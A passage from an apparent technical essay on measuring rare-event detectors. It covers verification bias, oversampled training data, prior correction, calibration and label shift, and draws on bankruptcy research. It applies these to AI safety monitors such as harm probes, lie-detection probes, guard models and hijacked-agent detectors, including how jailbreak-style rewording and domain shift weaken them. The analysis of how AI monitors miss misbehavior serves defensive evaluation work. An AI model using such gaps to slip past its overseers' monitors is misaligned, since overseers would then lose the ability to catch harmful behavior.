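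Verification bias occurs when a test's result determines which cases anyone verifies. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example from a study of appendicitis in children. Pain in the lower right abdomen had a recall of 96%, but 95% of the children without appendicitis had it too, because all 1,366 children in the study had undergone surgery and doctors rarely operate on a child without that pain. A keyword filter would also have high recall on transcripts that people had found by searching for the same keywords.

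Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 how to correct the bias when reviewers verify at least some unflagged cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, the running example's detector leaves 989,110 of a million cases unflagged. Suppose reviewers check every flag and a random tenth of the rest, where they find ten positives. (In practice, a company would check far fewer cases, chosen with unequal probabilities.)

| | Verified cases only | After correction |
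|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Positives not flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Recall | 98.9% | 90% |
| Negatives flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Negatives not flagged | 98,901 | 989,010 |
| False-positive rate | 9.2% | 1% |

The correction assumes that positives are equally common among the unflagged cases reviewers checked and those they didn't. Without the correction, recall and the false-positive rate are both too high. Precision is correct either way because reviewers checked every flagged case.

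*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that this simple version works only if the choice of cases to verify depends only on the test result. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 unflagged cases that users complained about and again find ten positives. Applying that 1% rate to all unflagged cases would give 9,891 missed positives and a recall of 8%, when the true recall is 90%. The company could correct for complaints separately if it had recorded them all, but it can't correct for unrecorded reasons why cases were chosen, or tell from the data whether there were any.

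Recall can also appear too high when reviewers verify flagged and unflagged cases by different methods. A company might have people read the flagged transcripts closely while an inexpensive model skims the others. If the model misses a subtle violation that the detector also missed, the case counts as a true negative. Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times as high (1.5 to 3.3) in studies that used different reference tests for positive and negative results as in studies that used a single test.

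De Groot and colleagues describe such a study, which tested whether patients who could straighten an injured elbow could safely go without an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it got an X-ray, and most of the others got only a phone call a week or so later. But 181 patients who could straighten their elbow had X-rays anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to estimate that the share of such patients without a fracture was below the 97% needed to rule fractures out reliably.

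The model under test can also filter the examples. Latent Guard detects harmful requests from a model's activations, and its developers trained it using harmful requests that the model had refused. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested it on requests with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style additions. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked these requests by harm better than Latent Guard did.

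The models in that study refused only 32% of the harmful requests, so a test limited to refused requests would have left out the other 68%, where a separate detector matters most. Mishra and colleagues also cite Karne's finding that safety classifiers and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit requests being easier for both the model and the detector to recognize.

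Tyagi and Heimersheim similarly kept a spam message only if the language model, when asked directly, leaned towards calling it spam. They did this to measure how well a probe reads the information in the model without counting the model's own mistakes against the probe, which is reasonable for studying probes. But the result overestimates how much spam the probe would catch in use if the probe does worse on spam that the model misclassifies.

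### Attacks that testers kept because they worked

Red-teaming can also make recall look too low. Testers may keep only the attacks that got past the detector. Suppose they try 1,000 attacks, detector A catches 900, and they save the other 100 as a test set. Detector A has a recall of 0% on this set, although it caught 90% of the attacks they tried. If detector B also catches 90% of attacks and its misses are unrelated to A's, it has a recall of about 90% on the saved attacks and looks far better than A.

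The comparison stays unfair if the testers add 100 new attacks, since A then has a recall of 45% and B still has 90%. Retraining A on the saved attacks could reverse the result without making A better at catching new ones. To compare the detectors fairly, testers would have to keep every attempt, including those that A caught, or collect attacks without using either detector.

Recall per attempt may not be the figure a company most needs, because a blocked attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that only blocks flagged requests should therefore consider how many attempts an attack takes. Recall per attempt matters more to a company that suspends accounts after the first flag, because it will probably catch a persistent attacker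 early.

### Many copies of a few attacks

Red-teamers often produce hundreds of variants of the same idea. If the detector catches one, it will probably catch most of the others, so each variant adds less information than a new attack would. When every template has *m* variants, the effective number of cases is approximately:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *n* is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for variants of the same template. Each case counts as an independent observation if ρ is 0, but all the variants of a template together count as only one if ρ is 1.

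Suppose the 1,000 positives in the running example are 20 variants each of 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template. They then provide about as much information as 95 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval for a measured recall of 90% widens from 88–92% to 82–95%. The same calculation applies to attacks by one red-teamer, who may reuse a few favorite methods. Developers can also get a realistic interval by repeatedly resampling whole templates or red-teamers instead of individual attacks.

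Variants of the same case mainly make recall less certain, but they also inflate it when they appear in both the training and test sets. The lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* avoided this inflation. It had more than 5,000 transcripts for each model but only about 450 different statements, so the researchers put all transcripts of a statement on the same side of the split. Their test sets contained roughly 1,500 transcripts based on about 135 statements, so the effective number of cases is somewhere between 135 and 1,500.

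Having a language model write more examples has similar limits. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a model to expand training sets that started with one to ten real spam messages. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the recall of their five best probes by ten percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real messages. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the writing model's style. The researchers also found that some of the generated messages were very similar to one another.

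Testing a detector on new topics isn't enough to show that its recall will hold in use if every case has the same format. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography and tested it on lies about science and history. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But the lies all followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template rather than deception. Testing more questions in the same format would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't show how many lies in other formats the probe would catch.

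## Correcting scores and thresholds learned from oversampled data

Developers add extra positives to training sets as well as test sets, and a detector trained on such data gives scores that are too high for real traffic. If half the training cases were harmful, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance that a case is harmful in a population where half of all cases are. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 9%. The correction subtracts a constant from the score's log-odds, but it works only if the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, and those from neural networks and language-model judges often aren't.

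### Why only the intercept shifts

Logistic regression, the method behind many activation probes, treats its weighted sum of features as the log odds that a case is positive:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

The constant β₀ is the intercept, and the other weights are the slopes. Suppose a developer keeps a random share *a* of all positives and a random share *b* of all negatives. Among cases with the same features, sampling then multiplies the ratio of positives to negatives by *a* / *b*. This adds ln(*a* / *b*) to the log odds regardless of the features, so the intercept changes by that amount and the slopes stay the same.

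The developer can work out *a* / *b* from the share of positives before and after sampling, because *s* / (1 − *s*) equals π / (1 − π) times *a* / *b*. Prior correction subtracts the logarithm of this ratio:

corrected β₀ = estimated β₀ − ln{[(1 − π) / π] × [*s* / (1 − *s*)]}

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the method to political scientists, using τ for our π and ȳ for our *s*. Epidemiologists usually credit the method to Prentice and Pyke (1979), while econometricians credit Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

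For a balanced training set and a base rate of 0.1%, the developer subtracts ln 999, or 6.9, from the log odds of each score. A score of 0.99 has log odds of 4.6, so subtracting 6.9 gives −2.3, or a probability of 9%. The table gives the true probability for other scores from a balanced training set.

| Raw score | At a 1% base rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
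| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Prior correction lowers every case's log odds by the same amount. The cases stay in the same order, so the ROC curve, the AUROC and the precision at any given recall don't change, and the detector gets no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. A developer who sets the threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of harmless chats, as Cunningham and colleagues did, doesn't need to correct the scores. The correction matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example to weigh the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm, or to estimate the number of violations by adding up scores.

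The derivation also assumes that the developer sampled at random within each class. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares all liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ from the random sample in having sought medical care and had the right tests, so the slopes are wrong too, and changing the intercept won't fix them. Attacks written by red-teamers may also differ systematically from real attacks, which would cause the same problem.

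### Weighting the training cases

A developer can weight the training cases so that the sample resembles real traffic, instead of correcting the model afterwards. Manski and Lerman proposed this method in 1977. Each positive gets a weight of π / *s* and each negative a weight of (1 − π) / (1 − *s*), where π is the base rate and *s* is the share of positives in the sample. With a balanced sample and a base rate of 0.1%, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998, so an error on a negative counts 999 times as much as an error on a positive.

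If the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, prior correction and weighting both approach the correct slopes as the sample grows. Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that, in large samples, prior correction is at least as precise as weighting when the developer keeps all positives and a random sample of the negatives.

If the formula is wrong, for instance because two features matter only in combination, the two methods give different approximations. Weighting gives the one that a very large random sample of real traffic would have produced, while prior correction keeps the one that best fits the oversampled data. King and Zeng therefore recommend prior correction to researchers who are confident of their model and weighting to everyone else. They also warn that the usual standard errors are badly wrong after weighting, so researchers need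 robust ones.

King and Zeng use armed conflict as their example. Only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries (0.34%) involved a conflict, and they show that researchers could skip nearly 300,000 of the peaceful ones with little loss. *Rare Events Logistic Regression for Dichotomous Dependent Variables with relogit*, a manual for the statistics package Zelig, applies both methods to a sample of 3,126 observations, a third of which are conflicts.

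| Slope (standard error) | Prior correction | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Major power involved | 2.43 (0.16) | 1.67 (0.28) |
| Balance of power | 1.05 (0.22) | 0.29 (0.42) |

Weighting made the standard errors of the slopes 1.5 to 2.3 times as large. It also changed the slopes themselves, and the difference for major powers is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that the logistic formula doesn't quite fit. If so, the weighted slopes are probably closer to what the full data would have given.

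Weighting and prior correction both require the true base rate, but weighting requires it before training. If the base rate later changes, or differs between two products, a developer who used weighting has to retrain the model, while one who used prior correction only has to change a constant. Researchers have tried both methods for predicting which firms will fail.

With neural networks, correcting probabilities after training can also lead to less error than weighting classes during training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize diseases in chest X-rays and objects in photographs. In one experiment, they wanted pneumonia, which appeared in 0.3% of the training data, to count 99 times as much as any other class. They trained some networks with that weight and others without it, then adjusted the unweighted networks' probabilities with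 the same formula as in prior correction. On the weighted measure of error, the unweighted networks had 7% less error, even though the weighted networks had been trained to minimize that measure. Training without weights also did better on average in the other six comparisons, by 1% to 27%.

They attribute the penalty to large weights, which leave the network little to gain from learning. Under a 99-to-1 weight, the best output is 99% for a case with a 50% chance of being positive and 99.7% for a case with an 80% chance, so learning to tell the two apart hardly reduces the error. The penalty may be smaller for detectors, since earlier studies of classifiers with only two classes found little difference between the two approaches. Autor and colleagues also gave extra weight to rare classes, while a developer who starts from a balanced set would give it to the common one.

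### When there are too few positives

King and Zeng propose a second correction, which has nothing to do with how the developer chose the share of positives. Even in a random sample, ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. A handful of positives seldom includes the ones that look most like negatives, so the model draws the boundary between the classes too close to the positives it has seen. For a model with one feature whose slope is already known, the resulting error in the intercept is roughly:

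bias ≈ (*s* − 0.5) / [*n* × *s* × (1 − *s*)]

In a random sample of *n* = 10,000 cases with ten positives, the intercept is about 0.05 too low, which makes the odds about 5% too low. Training on a balanced set makes the odds 999 times too high if the base rate is 0.1%. The small-sample correction raises the estimated probabilities, while prior correction lowers them.

The small-sample error grows when the model must also estimate the slopes. King and Zeng's full method therefore also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, by adding (0.5 − *p*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *V* to each probability *p*, where *V* is the variance of the case's estimated log odds. If *V* is 1, an estimate of 1% becomes 1.5%. King and Zeng compared this method with ordinary logistic regression in simulations with a single feature. They used each method to estimate how many times as likely an event was when the feature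 was high as when it was low. The true ratio was about seven.

| Average number of positives | Sample size | Share of positives | Difference between the methods, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 173 |
| 14 | 500 | 2.8% | 128 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 78 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 2.8% | 63 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.15% | 54 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

In King and Zeng's results, the size of the problem follows the number of positives almost exactly, whatever their share of the sample, though they conclude that no sample is large enough to avoid the problem if events are sufficiently rare. Allison (2012) explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 positives are a problem in a sample of 1,000 and may still be one in a sample of 100,000, while 2,000 positives in 100,000 cases are plenty.

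Wang's simulations show the same pattern. As the sample grew from 1,000 to a million cases and the average number of positives from 20 to 160, the mean squared error of the slope fell by a factor of nine, about in line with the eightfold rise in positives. Adding negatives therefore helps less and less. When the features are weak predictors, Wang's formulas imply that the variance of the slopes is (1 + positives / negatives) times what it would be with unlimited negatives, which is twice as large in a balanced set and 1.2 times as large with five negatives per positive. Measuring a very low false-positive rate, a separate task, still takes thousands of negatives. Copying the positives to balance the set adds no information, and it can increase the variance by up to a quarter if the number of copies varies at random.

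Allison recommends penalized likelihood, David Firth's method of correcting for small samples during fitting. King and Zeng found that its results were almost always within half a percent of those from their own correction. Williams (2018), in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, reports simulations by Heinz Leitgöb in which penalized estimates were unbiased even with very few events, while King and Zeng's method overcorrected somewhat in samples below 200.

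Penalized likelihood also gives finite estimates when the features separate the two classes perfectly, as they normally do for a probe with thousands of activations as inputs and only ten positive training examples. Ordinary logistic regression would push the slopes towards infinity and the training scores towards 0 and 1, where subtracting 6.9 from the log odds has no effect. A penalty keeps the scores finite but doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Allison cites a rule of thumb of ten positives per coefficient, by which a probe with 1,000 inputs would need 10,000 positives.

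### Thresholds based on costs

Let *C*(FP) be the cost of a false alarm and *C*(FN) the cost of a miss. If a case has probability *p* of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(FP) on average and leaving it costs *p* × *C*(FN). Flagging is the cheaper choice when *p* is at least:

threshold = *C*(FP) / [*C*(FP) + *C*(FN)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that also assigns costs to correct decisions, which suits human review because correct flags also take up reviewers' time. If each review costs *r* whether or not the flag is correct, and catching a violation avoids the whole cost of a miss, a case is worth flagging when *p* is at least *r* / *C*(FN).

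These thresholds apply to true probabilities. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, so the threshold is 1/101, or 0.0099. If the detector was trained on a balanced set and is used at a base rate of 0.1%, the developer can correct every score or just convert the threshold. The required odds of 0.01 become 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.909.

The next table shows what happens otherwise. It assumes the detector has an AUROC of 0.95, the log odds in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the raw scores are accurate for balanced data. Costs are per million cases, and each false alarm has a cost of 1.

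| Threshold on the raw score | Recall | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0099 (cost-based, uncorrected) | 99.9% | 792,100 | 1 | 792,200 |
| 0.5 (a common default) | 87.8% | 122,300 | 122 | 134,500 |
| 0.909 (cost-based, corrected) | 56.9% | 15,700 | 431 | 58,800 |
| Never flag | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Without the correction, the threshold of 0.0099 flags 79% of harmless cases, and the loss from its errors is over 13 times that of the right threshold. Even the default threshold of 0.5 is worse than switching the detector off. The developer who chose 0.0099 meant to accept 100 false alarms for each extra case of misbehavior caught, but accepted about 100,000.

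Elkan also worked out how to build a training set for which a threshold of 0.5 is correct. The developer starts from a sample with the real share of positives and multiplies the number of negatives by *C*(FP) / *C*(FN). In this example, that means keeping one negative in 100, or about ten for each positive. A balanced set with a threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms. Elkan still advises developers to train on the data as given and set the threshold afterwards, because changing the balance had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees he examined.

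A threshold tuned to maximize F1, like those in *PIDS-Bench*, also depends on the share of positives in the tuning data. The developer can correct for this by weighting the negatives so that their ratio to positives matches real use, then searching for the best threshold. The same search can minimize the total penalty for false positives and false negatives instead of maximizing F1. Higher scores must mean more harm, but the scores don't have to be probabilities. The search also needs enough negatives to measure the false-positive rate at high thresholds.

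### Scores that are not probabilities

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, derives the correction from Bayes' rule for any classifier that estimates probabilities, not only logistic regression. The method multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, this is the same as subtracting the constant from the log odds.

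The classifier must first be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of cases with a score of 0.9 are positive. Many detectors are poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine language models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. The models tended to be overconfident, and their scores were significantly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise found that the confidence of language-model judges greatly exceeds their accuracy.

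Overconfidence does more damage at low base rates. Suppose a detector's log odds are all twice as large as they should be. It would then score a case at 0.999 when the right score for balanced data is 0.969. On a balanced test set, few people would notice the difference. At a base rate of 0.1%, prior correction turns the first score into a probability of 50% and the second into 3%.

The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all log odds by a single number chosen on labeled data. The guard-model study found that it helped, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) showed on a standard set of images that the average prediction can still differ from the true share of a class afterward. The paper's method also adds a constant for each class. For a detector with two classes, this is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression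 with the original log odds as the only feature.

Language-model judges pose an additional problem because prior correction needs the share of positives in the training data, and a general-purpose model that a developer has only prompted has no such share. When the model rates a conversation as 90% likely to be harmful, nobody knows what base rate that figure reflects. To solve this, the developer can run the judge on a labeled set with a known share of positives, fit the logistic regression just described, and apply prior correction to the result with that set's share as *s*.

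A score's calibration also depends on how the developer obtains it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers. When asked for the probability that the first answer was better, it was off by 12 percentage points on average. Probabilities taken from the model's next-token predictions were off by 27 points. In cases where these probabilities averaged 3%, the first answer won 31% of the time, so the odds were too low by a factor of more than 14. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that linear probes on the judge's activations gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the judge, with less than a tenth of the computation. Both studies concern judges in general, and detecting rare harm is probably more demanding because only the very highest scores matter.

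At a base rate of 0.1%, a case is more likely than not to be harmful only if a calibrated detector trained on balanced data scores it above 0.999. In a balanced test set, one in 1,000 cases with a score of 0.999 should be harmless. If the actual rate is two in 1,000, the probability of harm in deployment is 33% instead of 50%, and a developer would need many thousands of cases with such scores to tell the difference. A judge that answers in whole percentages can't express this distinction. Its highest rating below certainty, 99%, corresponds to a 9% probability of harm in deployment, and a rating of 100% stays at 100% whatever the base rate.

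Good calibration on a benchmark may not hold elsewhere. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) illustrates with synthetic data that overall calibration error changes with the share of positives even when every score stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a calibration fitted on one task works on another.

### Estimating the new base rate from unlabeled cases

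Saerens and colleagues also proposed a way to correct scores when the new base rate is unknown. Researchers now call it label-shift adjustment. It first assumes that the new base rate equals the one in the training data. It then corrects the scores of all the new cases to that base rate, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. The result is the base rate under which the new data are most likely, unless the procedure gets stuck at a local optimum.

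The running example shows how it works. In a balanced population, a flagged case has a 98.9% probability of being positive and an unflagged one 9.2%. Among a million real cases with a base rate of 0.1%, the detector flags 10,890. Starting from 50%, the estimated base rate falls to 10.2% after one round, 2.1% after two and 0.9% after three, and eventually reaches 0.1%. With only two possible scores, an older method gives the same answer in one step:

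π = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

This formula is also unreliable when positives are rare. Almost all the flags are then false alarms, so a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can outweigh all the true positives. With 1,000 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate ran from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the same 10,890 flags, the formula gives a base rate of 0.66% at the low end of that interval and a negative base rate at the high end.

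Saerens and colleagues tested their method on data in which positives were much more common. They trained a neural network on artificial data with 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share of positives was 10%, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without adjustment, 93.6% after adjustment to the estimated share and 94.0% after adjustment to the true share. The estimated share averaged 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the older method. An error of about five percentage points had little effect on accuracy in this test, but at a base rate of 0.1% it would make the estimate about 50 times too high.

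The method is more accurate when the classifier is better calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to find the true share only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. In experiments in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), calibrating a classifier and then adjusting it with this method worked better than retraining it with weights.

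These corrections don't help if the cases within each class have changed too. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors of hijacked agents on four domains, such as banking and coding, and tested them on a fifth, holding out each of the five in turn. One detector, a small transformer that reads a numerical summary of each step, had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on familiar domains. In three of the new domains, it gave harmless sessions log odds 5.2 to 7.4 higher than it gave harmless training sessions, and its false-positive rate rose to between 5% and 11%. That shift is about as large as the 6.9 difference in log odds between a balanced set and a base rate of 0.1%. In the other two domains, recall at the same threshold fell instead, from 80% to 62% in one and 35% in the other.

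Abbasi and colleagues then tried to reset thresholds using 200 unlabeled sessions from the new domain. They chose the threshold that flagged the same share of sessions as in the original test. For the detector that uses behavior and tools, this cut the false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when only 2% of sessions were hijacked, the recall of the network that reads the sequence of tool calls fell to 12–27%.

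## What bankruptcy and takeover research found about oversampled and matched data

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to predict which firms will go bankrupt or become takeover targets. Both events are rare, so researchers built many early models from samples in which half the firms had failed or attracted a bid, and often tested them on similar samples. But bankruptcies and bids become public, so researchers can later check a model's predictions for every firm on a stock exchange. In one check, 96% of the firms that a model predicted would be takeover targets were not.

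### Bankruptcy models built on matched pairs

In 1968, Edward Altman paired 33 bankrupt firms with 33 healthy ones, a design that later studies followed. He used discriminant analysis to combine several financial ratios into the Z-score, which ranks firms by how much they resemble the bankrupt group. He was still updating the model three decades later, in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (Altman, 2000).

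Most later bankruptcy studies used the same design, often matching bankrupt and surviving firms by size or industry. *On the choice based sample bias in probabilistic bankruptcy prediction* (Skogsvik and Skogsvik, 2013) cites a 1984 survey by Zmijewski that found matched pairs in about 70% of earlier studies. Ohlson (1980) instead used 105 bankrupt and 2,058 surviving firms. Skogsvik and Skogsvik suggest that this more realistic mix may help explain why Ohlson's model continued to perform fairly well over time.

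Even Ohlson's 4.9% share of bankrupt firms is high compared with most national figures. *On Unbalanced Sampling in Bankruptcy Prediction* (Gruszczyński, 2019) lists the share of companies that filed for bankruptcy in 19 European countries in 2017. It ranged from 0.1% in countries such as Poland and Spain to 1.6% in Hungary, and was 1% or less in 15 of them. At a base rate of 1%, a model trained on Ohlson's mix would overstate each firm's odds of bankruptcy by a factor of five, and one trained on matched pairs would overstate them by a factor of 99.

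### The dispute over Zmijewski's experiment

Zmijewski tested how the share of bankrupt firms in the training sample affects a model's predictions. He fitted probit models, which are similar to logistic regression, to samples with different shares and applied each model to a separate set of 41 bankrupt and 800 surviving firms. The model trained on a sample in which half the firms were bankrupt gave these firms an average bankruptcy probability of 19%, and the model trained on a sample with 4.8% bankrupt firms gave them 5%. The actual share was 4.9%.

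An analyst has to correct each firm's probability before averaging, because the prior correction formula isn't linear. Applying the formula to the 19% average, as if it were a single firm's score, gives 1.2%, far below the true 4.9%. A company that estimates the number of violations by adding up a detector's scores likewise has to correct each score before adding.

Zmijewski also classified the firms as bankrupt or surviving, using a cut-off of 0.5 for every model. Models trained on a larger share of bankrupt firms classified too many firms as bankrupt. He concluded that the models classified more firms correctly as the training mix approached the real one. The gain may have been small, since Gruszczyński summarizes the same paper as finding no apparent effect on overall classification rates.

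The Skogsviks reply that the fixed cut-off produced this gain. They show that a model trained on too many bankrupt firms overstates every firm's probability of bankruptcy but still ranks the firms in the same order. The table gives their figures for a base rate of 2% and adds the equivalent for 0.1%.

| True probability | Probability from a half-bankrupt sample, 2% base rate | The same at a 0.1% base rate |
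|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 91% |
| 2% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |

At a base rate of 2%, a model fitted to a sample that is half bankrupt firms gives a firm with exactly average risk a 50% probability of bankruptcy. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore labels every firm with above-average risk as bankrupt. In Zmijewski's test, a score of about 0.95 from the half-bankrupt model corresponded to a true probability of 50%. The Skogsviks expect that with corrected probabilities, this model would have made about as many errors as the one fitted to the realistic mix.

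A cut-off of 0.5 on true probabilities is also right only if missing a bankruptcy costs no more than a false alarm, and a lender may well lose far more from a miss. If a miss cost 19.5 times as much, then at a cut-off of 0.5 the model fitted to a half-bankrupt sample would have had the right threshold for Zmijewski's test firms, and the model fitted to the realistic mix would have flagged too few of them.

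The Skogsviks are right that a different threshold can remove this kind of error, but they did not rerun Zmijewski's models. Their proof compares biased and unbiased probabilities for the same firms, not two models fitted to different data. A model fitted to fewer surviving firms has less precise slopes and may rank firms somewhat differently. To find out whether a balanced training set harms an AI detector, a developer should therefore compare AUROCs, or recall at the same false-positive rate, rather than accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

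Some evidence suggests that rankings from artificial samples can hold up. Gruszczyński cites a 2017 study in which the Z-score approach worked across many countries, although logistic regression did as well or better. Altman and colleagues, who ran the study, weighted their data to balance bankrupt and surviving firms, and warned that the resulting probabilities did not represent real default rates.

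### When the correction fails for matched pairs

Gruszczyński shows that the Skogsviks' formula is the same as prior correction, which he traces to a 1972 paper by Anderson. An analyst can make the correction in a logistic regression by changing the intercept, but has to convert each probability separately in a probit model like Zmijewski's. In one of Gruszczyński's examples, a Polish model fitted to 40 bankrupt and 40 non-bankrupt firms gives a company a 60% probability of bankruptcy. At a base rate of 2%, the corrected probability is 3%.

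Like King and Zeng, the Skogsviks require random sampling within each class. Matched pairs usually break this condition, even though the Skogsviks use them as their main example. Survivors chosen to resemble the bankrupt firms in size are not a random sample of survivors.

Suppose that 60% of firms are small and 3% of these fail, while 0.5% of large firms fail, so the overall base rate is 2%. In a sample matched on size, small firms are as common among the failed firms as among the survivors, so a model trained on it can't learn that small firms fail more often. If the model gives a firm a 60% probability of failure, prior correction with the overall base rate lowers this to 3%, while correction with the rate for the firm's size lowers it to 4.4% for a small firm and 0.75% for a large one. A detector trained on topic-matched requests has the same problem, and the solution is again to use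 a separate base rate for each group.

Gruszczyński also recommends a cut-off rule from Cramer (1999), which works poorly for AI monitoring. The rule sets the cut-off at the share of bankrupt firms in the sample, or at the base rate if the analyst has corrected the probabilities, so it flags every case with above-average risk. Under this rule, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 in the previous section's cost example would flag 12% of harmless cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.7%.

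### Why coefficients moved in a study of car suppliers

Platt and Platt (2002), in *Predicting Corporate Financial Distress*, considered Zmijewski's test weak because he had fitted only one model for each training mix. They first fitted a logistic regression with six financial ratios to 86 suppliers to car manufacturers, 24 of them financially distressed and 62 healthy. Then they removed healthy firms at random, fitted 50 models at each of seven sample sizes, and counted how many of the new coefficients fell within the 95% confidence intervals from the full set. The table shows four of the seven sizes.

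| Firms in the sample | Healthy firms per distressed firm | Coefficients within the original intervals | Distressed firms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2.54 | 97–98% | 92% |
| 77 | 2.21 | 40–54% | 95.5% |
| 65 | 1.71 | 26–40% | 97% |
| 56 | 1.33 | 14–24% | 98.5% |

Platt and Platt took this as proof that choice-based samples bias the coefficients. But choice-based sampling should change only the intercept of a logistic regression, as Hosek (1979) noted in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*. Reducing the healthy firms from 62 to 53 should have raised the intercept by 0.16 and left the slopes unchanged.

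The small number of firms is a more likely explanation. The theory applies to large samples, and this one had only four distressed firms per slope, fewer than the ten in the rule of thumb that Allison cites. The full model also classified 98% of the firms correctly, so the two groups hardly overlapped. Removing a few healthy firms near the boundary could separate the groups perfectly, and the slopes would then grow without limit.

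The significance levels fit this explanation. None of the six slopes differed significantly from zero at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so each confidence interval included zero, and any estimate outside the interval had moved by more than the slope's own size. Ordinary choice-based sampling would not cause so large a change after the loss of nine firms. Readers can't check how large the coefficients became because Platt and Platt did not publish them. They belong to the consulting firm that supplied much of the data.

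The rising share of correctly classified distressed firms does not show better detection either, because a higher intercept raises every firm's predicted probability of distress, so more firms of both kinds exceed a fixed cut-off. Platt and Platt warn that such figures can make analysts overconfident in a model.

Their data have another weakness that also affects AI test sets. They describe the 86 firms as the population of car suppliers, but most of the distressed firms came from the consulting firm's clients and most of the healthy ones came from a database of public companies. As a result, 21 of the 24 distressed firms were private and 58 of the 62 healthy firms were public. Classifying every private firm as distressed and every public firm as healthy would have been correct for 79 of the 86 firms, or 92%.

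Platt and Platt used ratios to reduce the effect of size, because the median public firm had about nine times the assets of the median private one. They also tested the model on nine more firms from the consulting firm's private-company data, where ownership should not have revealed which firms were healthy. The model classified all nine correctly, which is some evidence against the concern. But only four of the nine were healthy, and a model that raises no false alarms on four firms could still have a false-positive rate of 53%. A developer who takes harmful cases from red-teamers and harmless ones from a public chat collection should check for the same problem by testing how well the source alone predicts the label.

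### Three errors in matched accounting studies

Accounting researchers also use matched samples to study other rare events. In *Three Threats to Validity of Choice-Based and Matched-Sample Studies in Accounting Research*, Cram, Karan and Stuart (2009) criticized these researchers for treating matched pairs as two unrelated groups, ignoring the differences that remained after imperfect matching, and failing to weight cases that had different chances of entering the sample.

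To see how much the pairing can matter, suppose a developer pairs 1,000 harmful requests to an AI with 1,000 harmless ones on the same topics, and records which requests ask for exact quantities.

| | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both requests ask for quantities | 400 |
| Only the harmful request does | 180 |
| Only the harmless request does | 20 |
| Neither does | 400 |

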